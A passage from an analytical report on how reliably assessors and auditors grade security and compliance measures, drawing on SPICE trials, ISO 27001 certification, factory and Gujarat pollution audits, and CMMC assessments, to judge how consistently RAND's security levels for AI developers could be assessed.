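At the aircraft company, merging grades raised kappa for eight of the 11 processes that didn't already have perfect agreement. Kappa was highest with two grades for five of the eight. For software implementation, it rose from 0.33 with four grades to 0.45 with three and 0.68 with two. Project planning had its highest kappa with three. For quality assurance, agreement rose from 52% to 72% with two grades, but kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.19 because the assessors would also have agreed more often by chance.

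At Sanofi, merging mostly lowered weighted kappa:

| Attribute | Four grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process performance | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Performance management | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Work product management | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Process definition | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Process resources | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The zero arose because nearly all the ratings fell on one side of the two-grade scale. The choice of statistic may also explain part of the contrast with the aircraft company. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but merging the grades into two removes that credit because a two-grade scale has no near misses. The aircraft study used ordinary kappa, which gives no partial credit with any number of grades.

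Trained assessors can therefore use four grades without an obvious loss of reliability. But if a developer must fully meet every measure to reach a security level, the most important boundary is between "fully" and everything below it. Neither study tested a two-grade scale split at that point, because both combined "fully" with "largely". Across the aircraft company's 15 processes, the two-grade scale raised pooled agreement from about 79% to about 91%, but some of that gain came from no longer counting disagreements over whether a practice was fully adequate, which are the ones an assessor would most need to resolve for RAND's measures.

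### Time spent reconciling ratings

After rating separately, the assessors met to agree on a final rating. El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, measured how long this took at Sanofi, in person-minutes for each process instance. They distinguished processes that belong to a single project from those that span the organisation, such as providing skilled staff. With A as the share of the five ratings on which the assessors had agreed, their model gives:

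Organisation-wide processes: minutes = 70 − 125 × (A − 0.713)

Project processes: minutes = 38 + 11 × (A − 0.713)

The average agreement was 0.713. For an organisation-wide process, the model predicts 34 person-minutes if the assessors agreed on all five ratings and 84 if they agreed on three. Each extra disagreement adds 25 person-minutes, or about 12 minutes for each assessor. For project processes, disagreement had no detectable effect on the time.

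The model explains 63% of the variation in time, but only ten of the 40 process instances were organisation-wide, and the same two people assessed all of them. As a rough guide, if two assessors disagreed about 20 of RAND's measures and each dispute took 25 person-minutes, settling them would take a little over eight person-hours. Disputes about a developer's security culture could take much longer, particularly if the assessors had to interview people again.

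The assessors at Sanofi tended to agree less on the processes where they had spent more time collecting evidence (a correlation of −0.29). El Emam and colleagues took this to mean that assessors collect more evidence when they feel unsure. The extra evidence may still have reduced disagreement on those processes.

Reconciliation produces a single rating, but nobody in these trials checked whether a second pair of assessors would have agreed on the same rating. The aircraft study assumed that the reconciled ratings were more reliable. At Sanofi, the interviewees could "negotiate" the results at a final meeting by presenting further evidence. This can correct mistakes, but it may also reward the most persuasive staff.

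### What made assessors differ

The Sanofi researchers gave three explanations for disagreement between assessors who have seen the same evidence. The assessors' notes may differ, they may be unable to tell neighbouring grades apart, or one may interpret the grades more strictly than another. A clearer definition of "significant" would help with the last two, but it can't make up for evidence that an assessor failed to write down.

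Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997), in *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating*, found that agreement was generally high across individual practices but low for one. Low agreement on only one practice probably has more to do with its wording, or the evidence it requires, than with careless assessors. If a single verdict had depended on all of SPICE's practices, the rating of that one practice could have decided it.

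In a survey at a SPICE meeting in October 1996, 24 of 26 assessors said that the lead assessor's experience and competence had a high influence on reliability, and 22 said the same of the clarity of the process definitions. Only three thought it mattered much whether assessors were internal or external, though the results from the aircraft company suggest that it matters more than most of them thought.

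El Emam and Goldenson report one study, conducted during a training course, in which people who had only taken the training gave quite different ratings from those who had also carried out assessments. Timing also mattered for the lower capability levels, where assessors agreed more if they rated all the processes at the end than if they rated each one straight after examining it. The reviewers thought that waiting might give assessors a better picture of the whole organisation.

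Assessors also tended to rate well-run processes more consistently, perhaps because those processes leave better records. If the same is true for security, assessors will disagree most about developers with informal practices, and a high kappa at a mature company won't mean that assessors would agree as well about a young one.

### How far the results apply to RAND's measures

In these trials, assessors applied words like "largely" and "significant" to real organisations and often reached the same rating, so loose wording doesn't make agreement impossible. But they had a common rating scale, a detailed assessment model, a prescribed procedure, and training or experience in using them. Sanofi's two assessors had also worked together before. The results probably show what a well-prepared scheme for RAND's measures could achieve. Assessors working from RAND's text alone would lack these advantages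 and would probably do worse.

Discussion may also have increased agreement. Assessors rated each process before discussing it, but agreeing on a rating for one process could have aligned their thresholds for the next. At the aircraft company, the researchers found no statistically significant change in agreement as the assessment went on, but their test had less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

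Some of RAND's measures, such as 802.1x authentication, should be easier to grade than anything in SPICE. The measures most comparable to SPICE are those on staffing, culture and management, where the assessor has to judge how well an organisation does something.

The use of the results differs too. A SPICE capability level describes one process and, up to level 3, depends on at most five ratings. The company receives a profile of its strong and weak processes, so a mistaken rating distorts only part of the profile. An SL3 verdict combines more than a hundred measures, so assessors would disagree on nine or more of them even if they matched the 91% agreement that the aircraft company's assessors reached with two grades.

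## Differences between auditors in certification and inspection records

The SPICE researchers had two assessors rate the same process. A company that buys certification normally pays for one audit at a time, so audit records rarely include a second auditor's judgment of the same client. But these records cover thousands of cases in which the client had money or reputation at stake, unlike the trials and written cases.

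### How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it and decide whether it meets the standard. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies against general rules (ISO/IEC 17021-1) and extra rules for security audits (ISO/IEC 27006-1). These checks are meant to let customers in any country rely on a certificate from any accredited body. UKAS, in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, calls this principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

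In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors mainly review documents, and in the second they visit the company to check whether it does what the documents describe. Accredia's *ISO IEC 17021 2011 Audit process* (2011), a presentation of an earlier edition of the rules, shows that surveillance audits follow in the next two years.

A nonconformity is any failure to meet a requirement. Auditors grade it major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its "intended results", and minor if it doesn't. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept the client's plan for correcting minor ones. A company can therefore hold a certificate while still failing some requirements, so a certificate could not show that a developer meets every one of RAND's measures.

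Certificates also hide disagreement between auditors. If one auditor would raise three major nonconformities and another none, the client may get the same certificate either way, after correcting the problems in the first case.

### Where the standard asks for judgment

A company seeking certification assesses its own risks, decides how to treat them, and chooses its security controls. It records in a Statement of Applicability which controls from the standard's reference list it has adopted or left out. It also sets the boundary of the system that the auditors will examine. An AI developer that rates insider theft of its weights as unlikely could justify fewer controls than a rival with the same staff and model. The auditor then has to decide how far to question the risk assessment. RAND creates the same difficulty when it leaves decisions to the developer's security team.

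*The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues) reviewed 96 works on the standard published up to November 2020. Researchers commonly described its requirements as guidance on what to achieve, with companies left to work out how, and several said that much depends on the expertise of the people in charge. The rules for auditors still leave some room for interpretation. In the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1, ISO (2024) made the annex on how much time an audit needs binding, but the annex on how to review the controls is only informative.

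Grading a nonconformity takes judgment too, as a dispute in European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* shows. A company applied for certification under ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Its auditors found no proof that the management's periodic review had covered two required topics, but they graded this minor because the quality department had dealt with both elsewhere. The company added the topics to its template, promised to use it the following year, and received its certificate.

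RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, objected that the auditors had certified a company that demonstrably failed a requirement, and that the finding would have been major under the previous edition of the rules. The March 2018 reply was that the grade depends on context. Even two companies of similar size in the same business may want different results from their management systems, so the same failure could be major at one and minor at the other. Everyone in the dispute accepted the same facts and had read the same definition.

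Certification bodies may also use categories of their own. One asked whether it could record "observations", meaning findings that might lead to a nonconformity in future. European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) allows this if auditors can clearly tell observations from opportunities for improvement. It rejects the body's definitions of major and minor nonconformities because they didn't make clear that the client must have failed a requirement. Schellman, another certification body, uses "opportunity for improvement" for a control that could cause more severe findings later if nobody addresses it, which is close to the first body's "observation". Clients needn't act on either, so whether a client has to correct a weakness depends on whether the auditor sees it as a present failure or a future problem.

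### What researchers know about certification bodies

Steve Watkins, who chairs the British committee for security standards, says in CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that the rules for certification bodies give users "a consistent level of confidence" in accredited certificates. The best test of that claim would be for two bodies to audit the same company without seeing each other's results. Culot and colleagues list no such comparison among the topics researchers had studied, and they note that even the audit process had received little attention. The studies of how certification auditors work concern ISO 9001, and neither of the two below compared auditors' verdicts on the same client.

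*Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* (Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with managers at three South African certification bodies. ISO 19011 is the international guidance on how to plan and carry out audits. The managers understood the process in broadly the same way but interpreted some clauses differently, and so wrote different instructions for their auditors. Many auditors freelance for several bodies and have to follow each one's instructions. The same auditor might therefore judge a client differently depending on which body sent her, although the study didn't test this.

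All the managers had attended the same training in ISO 19011 but evidently still differed in their interpretations. They also described auditors who added requirements that weren't in the standard, and certification bodies that granted certificates in return for business. These claims come from a few people in the industry. Seven of the ten accredited bodies the researchers approached didn't take part, and those may be better or worse.

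For *Quality management system auditing*, Kuceja (2017) recorded five audits at small companies and then interviewed the auditors about how they reached their judgments. The auditors arrived with a detailed idea of what they should find, whatever the company did, and showed little interest in its structure or policy. They also looked more at the results of a process than at how it worked. Kuceja concluded that a certificate does not guarantee that a company conforms to the standard.

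Auditors who share a fixed idea of what a good company looks like may all miss the same problems. The thesis covers only five companies and includes no second audit of any of them, so it can't show how often auditors would agree.

### Strict auditors and weak clients

Counting the problems that each auditor reports can't measure strictness if the auditors have no clients in common, just as with examiners who share no candidates. Suppose auditor A reports an average of 12 unmet measures per client and auditor B reports eight. Ignoring random error, the gap has two parts:

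average<sub>A</sub> − average<sub>B</sub> = (S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>) + (W<sub>A</sub> − W<sub>B</sub>)

The average number of failed measures an auditor records per client depends on how many the clients really fail and how many failures the auditor adds or overlooks. The records give only the combined number. If auditor A records four more failures per client than auditor B, A may be stricter by four, A's clients may be weaker by four, or A may be stricter by ten with clients that are stronger by six. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the total difference more precise, but would not show how much of it comes from the auditors and how much from their clients.

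The comparison is less reliable when clients choose their own auditor. If B overlooks four unmet measures at every client, companies with poor security have a reason to hire B. If B's clients actually fail four more measures than A's, both auditors will report the same average number of unmet measures and appear equally strict.

Random assignment deals with this by making W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> equal apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as each auditor gets more clients. If the true number of unmet measures has a standard deviation of five across clients, and each auditor receives 25 clients at random, the difference between their clients' averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/25), or 1.4. A gap of four would then be strong evidence that A is stricter. With four clients each, the standard deviation is 3.5, and a gap of four could easily be chance. There are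 few frontier AI developers, so random assignment alone would reveal little about their assessors.

Auditing each client twice works better with small samples, because W is the same for both auditors and cancels out. It also reveals disagreements that averages hide. For example, two auditors might each report ten unmet measures at a company but have only five in common. The second audit has to follow soon after the first, or the client may have fixed some of the problems in between.

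### Factory audits of the same supplier

A cheaper alternative is to compare audits of the same client at different times. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) does this with 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations.

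The researchers compared each factory only with itself, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories improved from one audit to the next. A second audit found nearly one violation fewer than the first, and a fourth found almost three fewer. Without that adjustment, an auditor who returned to a factory would have looked lenient because the factory had improved.

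| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | Nobody had | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| Best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | One course fewer | 0.14 more (2%) |
| All-female team | All-male team | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| Supplier or its agent paid | Customer paid | 0.6 fewer (8%) |

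Teams also recorded more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the company, though each extra year added less. The published coefficients imply that a team would record about 20% more violations if that member had five years at the company rather than one. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. A manager might conclude that auditing skills come more from specific training and practice than from general education.

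Most of these differences are small, but they add up. In the researchers' model, a supplier-paid audit by an all-male team with a returning member would record about 17% fewer violations than a customer-paid audit by a mixed team of newcomers. At an average factory, that is about one fewer violation.

These are also differences between averages, so the study can't be used to estimate how much any two teams would disagree. Two teams with the same training and experience could still record very different violations at the same factory.

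The company didn't assign teams at random. It told Short and colleagues that it chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, none of which should depend on how many violations a factory had. Further statistical checks gave no sign that assignment had distorted the results. Customers nearly always decided who would pay for an audit, and interviews suggested that they didn't base this on the factory's record. This evidence makes the comparisons more convincing than most, though a factory may still have changed between audits in ways the records don't capture.

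The study has no independent check on which teams were right. Short and colleagues treat finding more violations as a sign of a better audit, which is plausible for problems such as a blocked fire exit. But they also refer to research on government inspectors in which newcomers cited every trivial breach while veterans used discretion, so a higher count isn't always more accurate.

The wording of the rules probably explains little of the variation. The researchers left out categories, including dormitories, canteens and the right to organise, that auditors interpreted differently across countries or that applied only to some factories. They kept only yes-or-no items that, according to the company, its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere. The number of violations still varied with who did the audit and who paid for it.

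### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the state's regulator changed this system for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 factories.

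For two years, these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The other factories kept the old system, and the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of them.

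The legal limits are numbers, such as 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air, so the auditors had no vague wording to interpret. Auditors chosen by the factories still reported 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
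| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row is the auditors' compliance rate minus the colleges'. The reform removed about four-fifths of this false compliance.

Factories in both the old and reformed systems knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day. That would explain part of the gap under the old system, but not why the gap was much smaller under the reformed one or why so many readings landed just below the limit.

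Differences in competence between audit firms don't explain the result either, because some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the reformed system. These firms could have sent their better staff to those factories, and the within-firm comparison was less precise when Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' readings directly with the colleges'. Still, incentives are the most likely reason for most of the change.

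The reform changed several incentives at once. Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The reform raised the fee to 45,000 rupees, stopped factories from replacing strict auditors, and introduced a real chance that inaccurate reports would be exposed. The researchers tested these changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

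The old system would have looked reliable in a study of how often auditors agreed. Two auditors who each passed 93% of readings at random, without measuring anything, would agree on 87% of them, though kappa would be zero. If both knew which few factories were too notorious to pass, kappa would be high as well, and only comparison with the colleges' measurements would show that the grades were wrong.

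Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI developers and their assessors may have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat. However, an engineer can check a pollution audit by remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, whereas no instrument measures whether a developer's remote work policies are "stringent".

### Wording, skill and incentives

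Two assessors who reach opposite verdicts on a developer may have read a measure differently, may differ in skill, or may face different pressures. Readers can't tell which from the grades alone. In the earlier example, the developer searches for intruders every quarter, and SL3 includes the measure "Frequent compromise assessment". Assessor A grades the measure met and assessor B grades it unmet.

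If A and B disagree after seeing the same four reports from the past year, the wording is probably the cause. But B may have asked for the reports and found that two of the four searches covered only office laptops, which A never thought to check. In that case A lacks a skill, and would probably change the grade after seeing B's evidence. The auditing company's managers told Short and colleagues that experienced factory auditors similarly learn to detect child labour even when no children are present on the day.

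A third possibility is that A noticed the gap and left it out of the report because the developer is a valued client. This cause is the hardest to detect, since A can defend the grade by claiming to have read the measure generously. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a factory had to write down a false number, which a second measurement could expose, whereas an assessor who wants to please a developer only has to accept its view of what "frequent" means. Loose wording therefore makes it easier to favor a paying client, and some disagreement that looks like a problem of interpretation may come from that incentive.

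The direction of the disagreements is a clue to their cause. Honest differences over wording can go either way, as with the CVSS users who moved ratings up about as often as down. Financial pressure from clients pushes grades towards "met". Lack of skill often does too, because an assessor who misses a problem will grade the measure as met. A lenient pattern therefore doesn't prove that financial pressure is the cause.

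An experiment could separate the effects of wording, skill and incentives by giving each developer two assessors and varying one thing at a time. Disagreement caused by wording should be greater on loose measures than on firm ones, such as the caps on access to the weights. To test skill, the organisers could show each assessor the other's evidence and record who changes a grade. To test incentives, they could randomly assign either the developer or a central fund to choose and pay each assessor, and have a third team recheck a sample of the grades. Comparing payment arrangements would require more developers than there are at the frontier, so the organisers might have to include other technology companies.

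## US defence contractor assessments

US defence contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The Defense Department has tried to turn these broad requirements into a scheme that hundreds of assessors can apply to companies of every size. RAND did not attempt this for its security levels, but the department's experience is directly relevant to SL3, which borrows the measures in NIST SP 800-171.

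GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes three kinds of assessment under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) scheme. Some contractors assess themselves. Others need a certificate from a private assessment firm authorised by a non-profit body called The Cyber AB. Contractors with the most sensitive unclassified work also need an assessment by a government team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors for about 200,000 companies that supply the department.

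The department had planned to require private assessments more widely from November 2026, but it suspended that step in July. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that critics had called the scheme too onerous and costly for small and medium-sized businesses. Inconsistent grading doesn't seem to have been the main complaint. For now the department relies on self-assessments and selected government assessments. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the department's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

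### One requirement, taken apart

One of the 110 requirements reads, "Disable identifiers after a defined period of inactivity." An identifier is the name a system uses for a user, a group or a device. The requirement exists because an attacker who takes over a forgotten account can use it for a long time before anyone notices.

NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-171A, splits this sentence into two assessment objectives, which are that the company has defined the period of inactivity and that it disables identifiers once that period has passed. The assessor decides whether each is true, and under CMMC the requirement is met only if both are. The guide treats the other requirements the same way, for a total of 320 objectives.

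The guide then lists three methods of gathering evidence. An assessor can examine the company's account policy, its system settings and a list of accounts with their last logins. The assessor can also interview administrators about how they find and disable unused accounts, and test whether the mechanism disables an account that has been idle too long. Assessors choose the methods and items that give them enough confidence, and don't have to use everything the guide suggests.

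This split settles several questions that RAND leaves open. An assessor knows that a company must have a written rule and follow it, and that success on one objective can't offset failure on the other. But the guide lets the company choose how long an account may stay idle, which is the hardest question. A company that disables idle accounts within a few weeks but never wrote down a limit fails, while one that wrote down a limit of one year and keeps to it could pass, although its forgotten accounts stay open for much longer. Assessors will agree more often on these grades, but the grades are a weaker measure of security. If someone split RAND's "Frequent compromise assessment" in the same way, assessors would check whether the developer had set an interval and kept to it, without having to decide whether a quarterly search is frequent.

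The guide also does not specify how much evidence is enough. It describes three degrees of coverage, but again uses inexact phrases such as "representative sample" and "sufficiently large sample".

Assessors also need to know which systems to examine. The requirements apply where a contractor handles controlled unclassified information, which the department is supposed to mark. Harper quotes a post in which the department's technology office acknowledges feedback that the department's marking is "inconsistent". Two assessors who disagree about whether an unmarked technical drawing counts as controlled unclassified information could choose different computers to examine before either considers idle accounts.

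### Two disputed grades

The requirement on inactive accounts was also the subject of a rare documented disagreement between people who had watched the same assessment. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported it in the *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025).

A firm that wants to assess contractors must first pass a DIBCAC assessment against the same 110 requirements. The Inspector General's auditors accompanied DIBCAC on three of these assessments. They read the same policies, joined the interviews and watched the assessors check each requirement. The auditors agreed with every grade at one firm and with all but one at each of the other two. Both disputed grades were for the requirement on inactive accounts, which DIBCAC had marked as met.

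One of the firms had two employees. Its administrators regularly looked for unused accounts and disabled them, but the firm hadn't set how long an account could be inactive before it had to be disabled. DIBCAC's assessors said the firm met the intent of the requirement, because with two employees it would probably never need to disable either account. The auditors replied that the requirement doesn't depend on headcount and that the firm might grow. DIBCAC's parent agency later conceded that the grade should have been "not met".

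The other firm disabled user accounts after 90 days but had no process for group accounts, which several people share. The assessors had historically treated group accounts as forbidden, so they saw no need for a rule about disabling them. The auditors pointed out that neither NIST nor the department forbids group accounts. The agency then defended the grade by arguing that the firm's cloud service didn't allow group accounts and that nobody had seen any. The service could in fact create them, but doing so would break its licence terms. The auditors asked for a copy of the terms and kept their finding in the meantime.

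The assessors and auditors agreed on 328 of 330 grades (99.4%) across the three firms. But a single unmet requirement meant failure, so by the auditors' grades two of the three firms should have failed, which the percentage doesn't show. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is zero for those two firms because the assessors graded all 220 items as met. When one rater gives every item the same grade, agreement can't exceed what chance predicts.

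Three assessments are too few to estimate a rate, and the auditors weren't independent graders, since they saw the assessors' evidence and heard their reasoning. Still, the case shows that experienced assessors can grade a requirement's purpose instead of its text even when the requirement is split into objectives. At the two-person firm, their reading was arguably the more sensible one, but a stricter colleague could overturn it just by quoting the first objective.

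The Inspector General wanted the department to add group accounts to its assessment guide. The department declined, saying NIST's text already covers groups. The Inspector General also wanted assessors to retest the requirement at every authorised firm. DIBCAC's parent agency promised an email to all staff, further training, and a review of a quarter of the assessments of those firms from the previous two years.

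### How much evidence assessors would collect

*The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) reports a survey of certified assessors about how they choose what to check. Therrien and Hastings emailed 556 people listed in The Cyber AB's directory and got 17 usable responses, about 3%. Ten respondents had carried out more than ten CMMC assessments, and nine of the 16 who gave their years of experience had spent over ten years in security or auditing.

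The survey described a company with 200 users at four locations that claimed to meet all the access control requirements. It asked what percentage of user accounts or systems the assessor would sample. Answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%. Several people suggested 10–20%, and several refused to name a percentage. Many said the sample size would depend on the quality of the evidence, or that they would cover each location, login method and level of privilege.

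For records such as staff training or vulnerability scans, some assessors would accept a single example, while others would check every training record. The fixed-choice questions also divided them:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much sampling is enough for a high-risk control? | Under 10%: 2; 10–25%: 5; 26–50%: 2; over 50%: 0; depends: 8 |
| Does your firm provide a sampling method? | Yes: 5; no: 12 |
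| How much guidance on sampling do existing standards give? | None: 7; minimal or unclear: 2; general principles: 5; highly detailed: 2 |
| How often have you seen assessors sample inconsistently? | Very frequently: 3; occasionally: 9; rarely: 2; never: 3 |
| Do you attribute assessment problems to unclear or inconsistent sampling? | Yes: 5; no: 11; unsure: 1 |

The answers about guidance are odd because the assessors all work under the same scheme and presumably had much the same documents in mind. Where a firm provided no method, individual assessors or their teams usually made up their own. Fourteen of the 17 said they consider the size and complexity of the environment, 13 rely on experience or judgment, and 12 consider risk or how critical the control is. Only two use a quantitative or statistical model.

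To see how much a sampling plan can matter, suppose some of the 200 accounts belong to people who have left the company, and an assessor grades the requirement unmet after finding even one. If the assessor picks accounts at random, the chance of finding none, and therefore grading the requirement met, is:

| Leavers' accounts still open | Sample of 4 (2%) | Sample of 30 (15%) | Sample of 190 (95%) |
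|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 85% | 5% |
| 10 | 81% | 19% | Almost 0% |
| 50 | 31% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With ten such accounts, an assessor who samples four and a colleague who samples 30 would reach opposite grades about 69% of the time.

### From sampling plans to verdicts

Therrien and Hastings asked assessors what they would sample but didn't give them evidence to grade, so the survey can't show how often their verdicts would differ. Assessors who took very different samples would still give the same grade if nearly all the accounts were in order, or if so many were not that any sample would reveal the problem.

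The range of answers may also exaggerate the difference in evidence. An assessor who samples 2% of accounts may also plan to inspect the central setting that disables all of them automatically, and one good test of that setting can provide better evidence than checking many accounts. The question was also loosely worded, since it asked about "user accounts or systems". Checking every system is realistic at a company with six servers, but checking every account is a lot of work. Finally, the range depends only on the highest and lowest answers, and Therrien and Hastings don't report how many people gave them, so there may have been only one at each end.

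Who chose to reply may also have skewed the results. Assessors who have argued with colleagues about sampling have more reason to answer a survey on it than those who have never thought about it, which would inflate the share who reported inconsistency. The bias could also go the other way if assessors with careless habits didn't reply. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 17 would run from about 47% to 87%. The researchers ran the survey partly because they had seen inconsistent sampling in practice, and a single researcher sorted the written answers into themes without a second person checking. I'd treat the survey as good evidence that assessors' plans can differ enormously, but weak evidence of how often they do.

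The last row of the survey table complicates the researchers' argument that inconsistent sampling makes assessments less reliable. Twelve people had seen inconsistent sampling very frequently or occasionally, yet 11 didn't attribute assessment problems to it, so at least six people must have seen it without attributing problems to it. They may have found that different samples usually led to the same grade, or that teams settled their differences before the contractor noticed. They may also have been thinking of delays and arguments rather than wrong certificates, because assessors rarely learn that a certificate was wrong.

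Most respondents wanted some standard guidance but opposed fixed percentages. They were right to oppose them, because the number of accounts an assessor needs to check barely grows with the size of the company. If 5% of accounts are faulty, an assessor at a 200-user company needs to check 51 of them, about a quarter, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a company with 20,000 users, the number is 59, or 0.3%. Under a flat 10% rule, the assessor at the small company would check 20 accounts and have a 34% chance of missing every faulty account, while the assessor at the large one would have to check 2,000. Guidance could instead set the failure rate that a sample should detect and the required probability of detecting it. Assessors would still have to judge which accounts matter most, since one open administrator account may be worse than 20 ordinary ones.

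### Whether the firms were qualified

The Inspector General's audit mainly covered how assessment firms get their authorisation. The auditors reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 firms that held authorisation in September 2023. They found problems with two of the 12 requirements that firms had to satisfy.

The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the firms, possibly because it lost the documents when it changed computer systems. It also authorised four firms without verifying that their quality control leads were certified. These leads observe an assessment team and check that its work is accurate and complete, so they are a firm's main safeguard against inconsistent grading. The Cyber AB's chief executive said the leads didn't need technical skills. The department said it had told The Cyber AB about the certification requirement, but only verbally.

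When a firm claimed to employ someone, The Cyber AB checked only that the person had an email address in the company's format. It had no other evidence of employment for the assessors at seven of the 11 firms and the quality control leads at ten. The auditors noted that a former employee's address may still work if nobody deletes it.

The audit didn't recheck any private firm's grades, so these findings don't show that the firms graded contractors wrongly. It also looked only at files from before the scheme took effect in December 2024. The department said all the firms would need fresh authorisation before starting assessments under the new rules, which also require the quality reviewer to be a certified assessor from outside the team. But the Inspector General still considered five of its ten recommendations unresolved, including one for a process to confirm that firms meet every requirement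 before they receive authorisation.

The audit also suggests that some would-be assessors struggled with the requirements. DIBCAC had planned to assess four candidate firms in early 2024 but judged one unready because it had misinterpreted the requirements and objectives. Another firm, which DIBCAC assessed in December 2022, had failed to implement 23 of the 110 requirements and had never carried out the risk assessments that one of those requirements depends on.

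### Overriding a certificate

The government can reassess a contractor that a private firm has certified. Under *Government Roles and Responsibilities* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the department investigates if there are signs that a contractor's certification is in doubt. Tips can come from an assessment firm, The Cyber AB or anyone who knows the contractor's security. The department may then have DIBCAC assess the contractor. If DIBCAC finds that the contractor does not meet the requirements, its result takes precedence over the existing status, and the contractor may face the usual contractual penalties.

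This determines which grade counts, but that grade may still be wrong. DIBCAC's own assessors passed the two-person firm without a defined period. The share of certificates that DIBCAC overturns would also be a biased estimate of how often assessors disagree, because reassessments start from a suspicion that something is wrong. A contractor's security may also have changed since it was certified, which can be up to three years earlier.

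eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires at least two certified assessors on each team and a review of every assessment by a quality reviewer who wasn't on the team. A contractor that disputes a verdict appeals first to the firm that assessed it, where the same quality reviewer manages the appeal. That reviewer has already reviewed the team's work and is employed by the firm whose verdict is in question.

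If either side is still dissatisfied, the case goes to The Cyber AB. The Cyber AB's *Appeals Process* (2024) provides for a board of at least three people, none of whom took part in the original decision. Some may be experts in law or ethics rather than assessors. The board investigates, normally holds a hearing, and decides by majority vote. Its ruling is final. Appeals against DIBCAC's own verdicts go to a quality assurance review team within DIBCAC.

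Appeals mostly correct grades that are too strict, because a contractor has reason to contest an "unmet" it considers unfair but won't contest a "met" it didn't deserve. Government reassessment can correct lenient grades, but only for contractors that attract suspicion. Neither process would correct a lenient grade at a company that nobody reports.

### What self-assessments reveal

Self-assessment scores show what contractors believe, or are willing to report, about themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance, so the score can fall below zero. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissions a yearly survey of these scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports the latest results, from 302 contractors, and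 Cybersecurity Dive gives the earlier averages.

| Year | Average score | Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Even a contractor with the 2026 average score of 51 has lost 59 points, which means it fails at least 12 requirements. Only 63% of respondents said they had adopted multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), which NIST SP 800-171 requires.

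The fall in confidence is harder to interpret. Contractors preparing for outside assessment may have lost confidence because they discovered how much evidence the objectives require, or because they know they raised their scores to win contracts. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Confidence was highest in the year when scores were lowest, so it is a poor guide to accuracy. CyberSheath also has a commercial interest in contractors' doubts.

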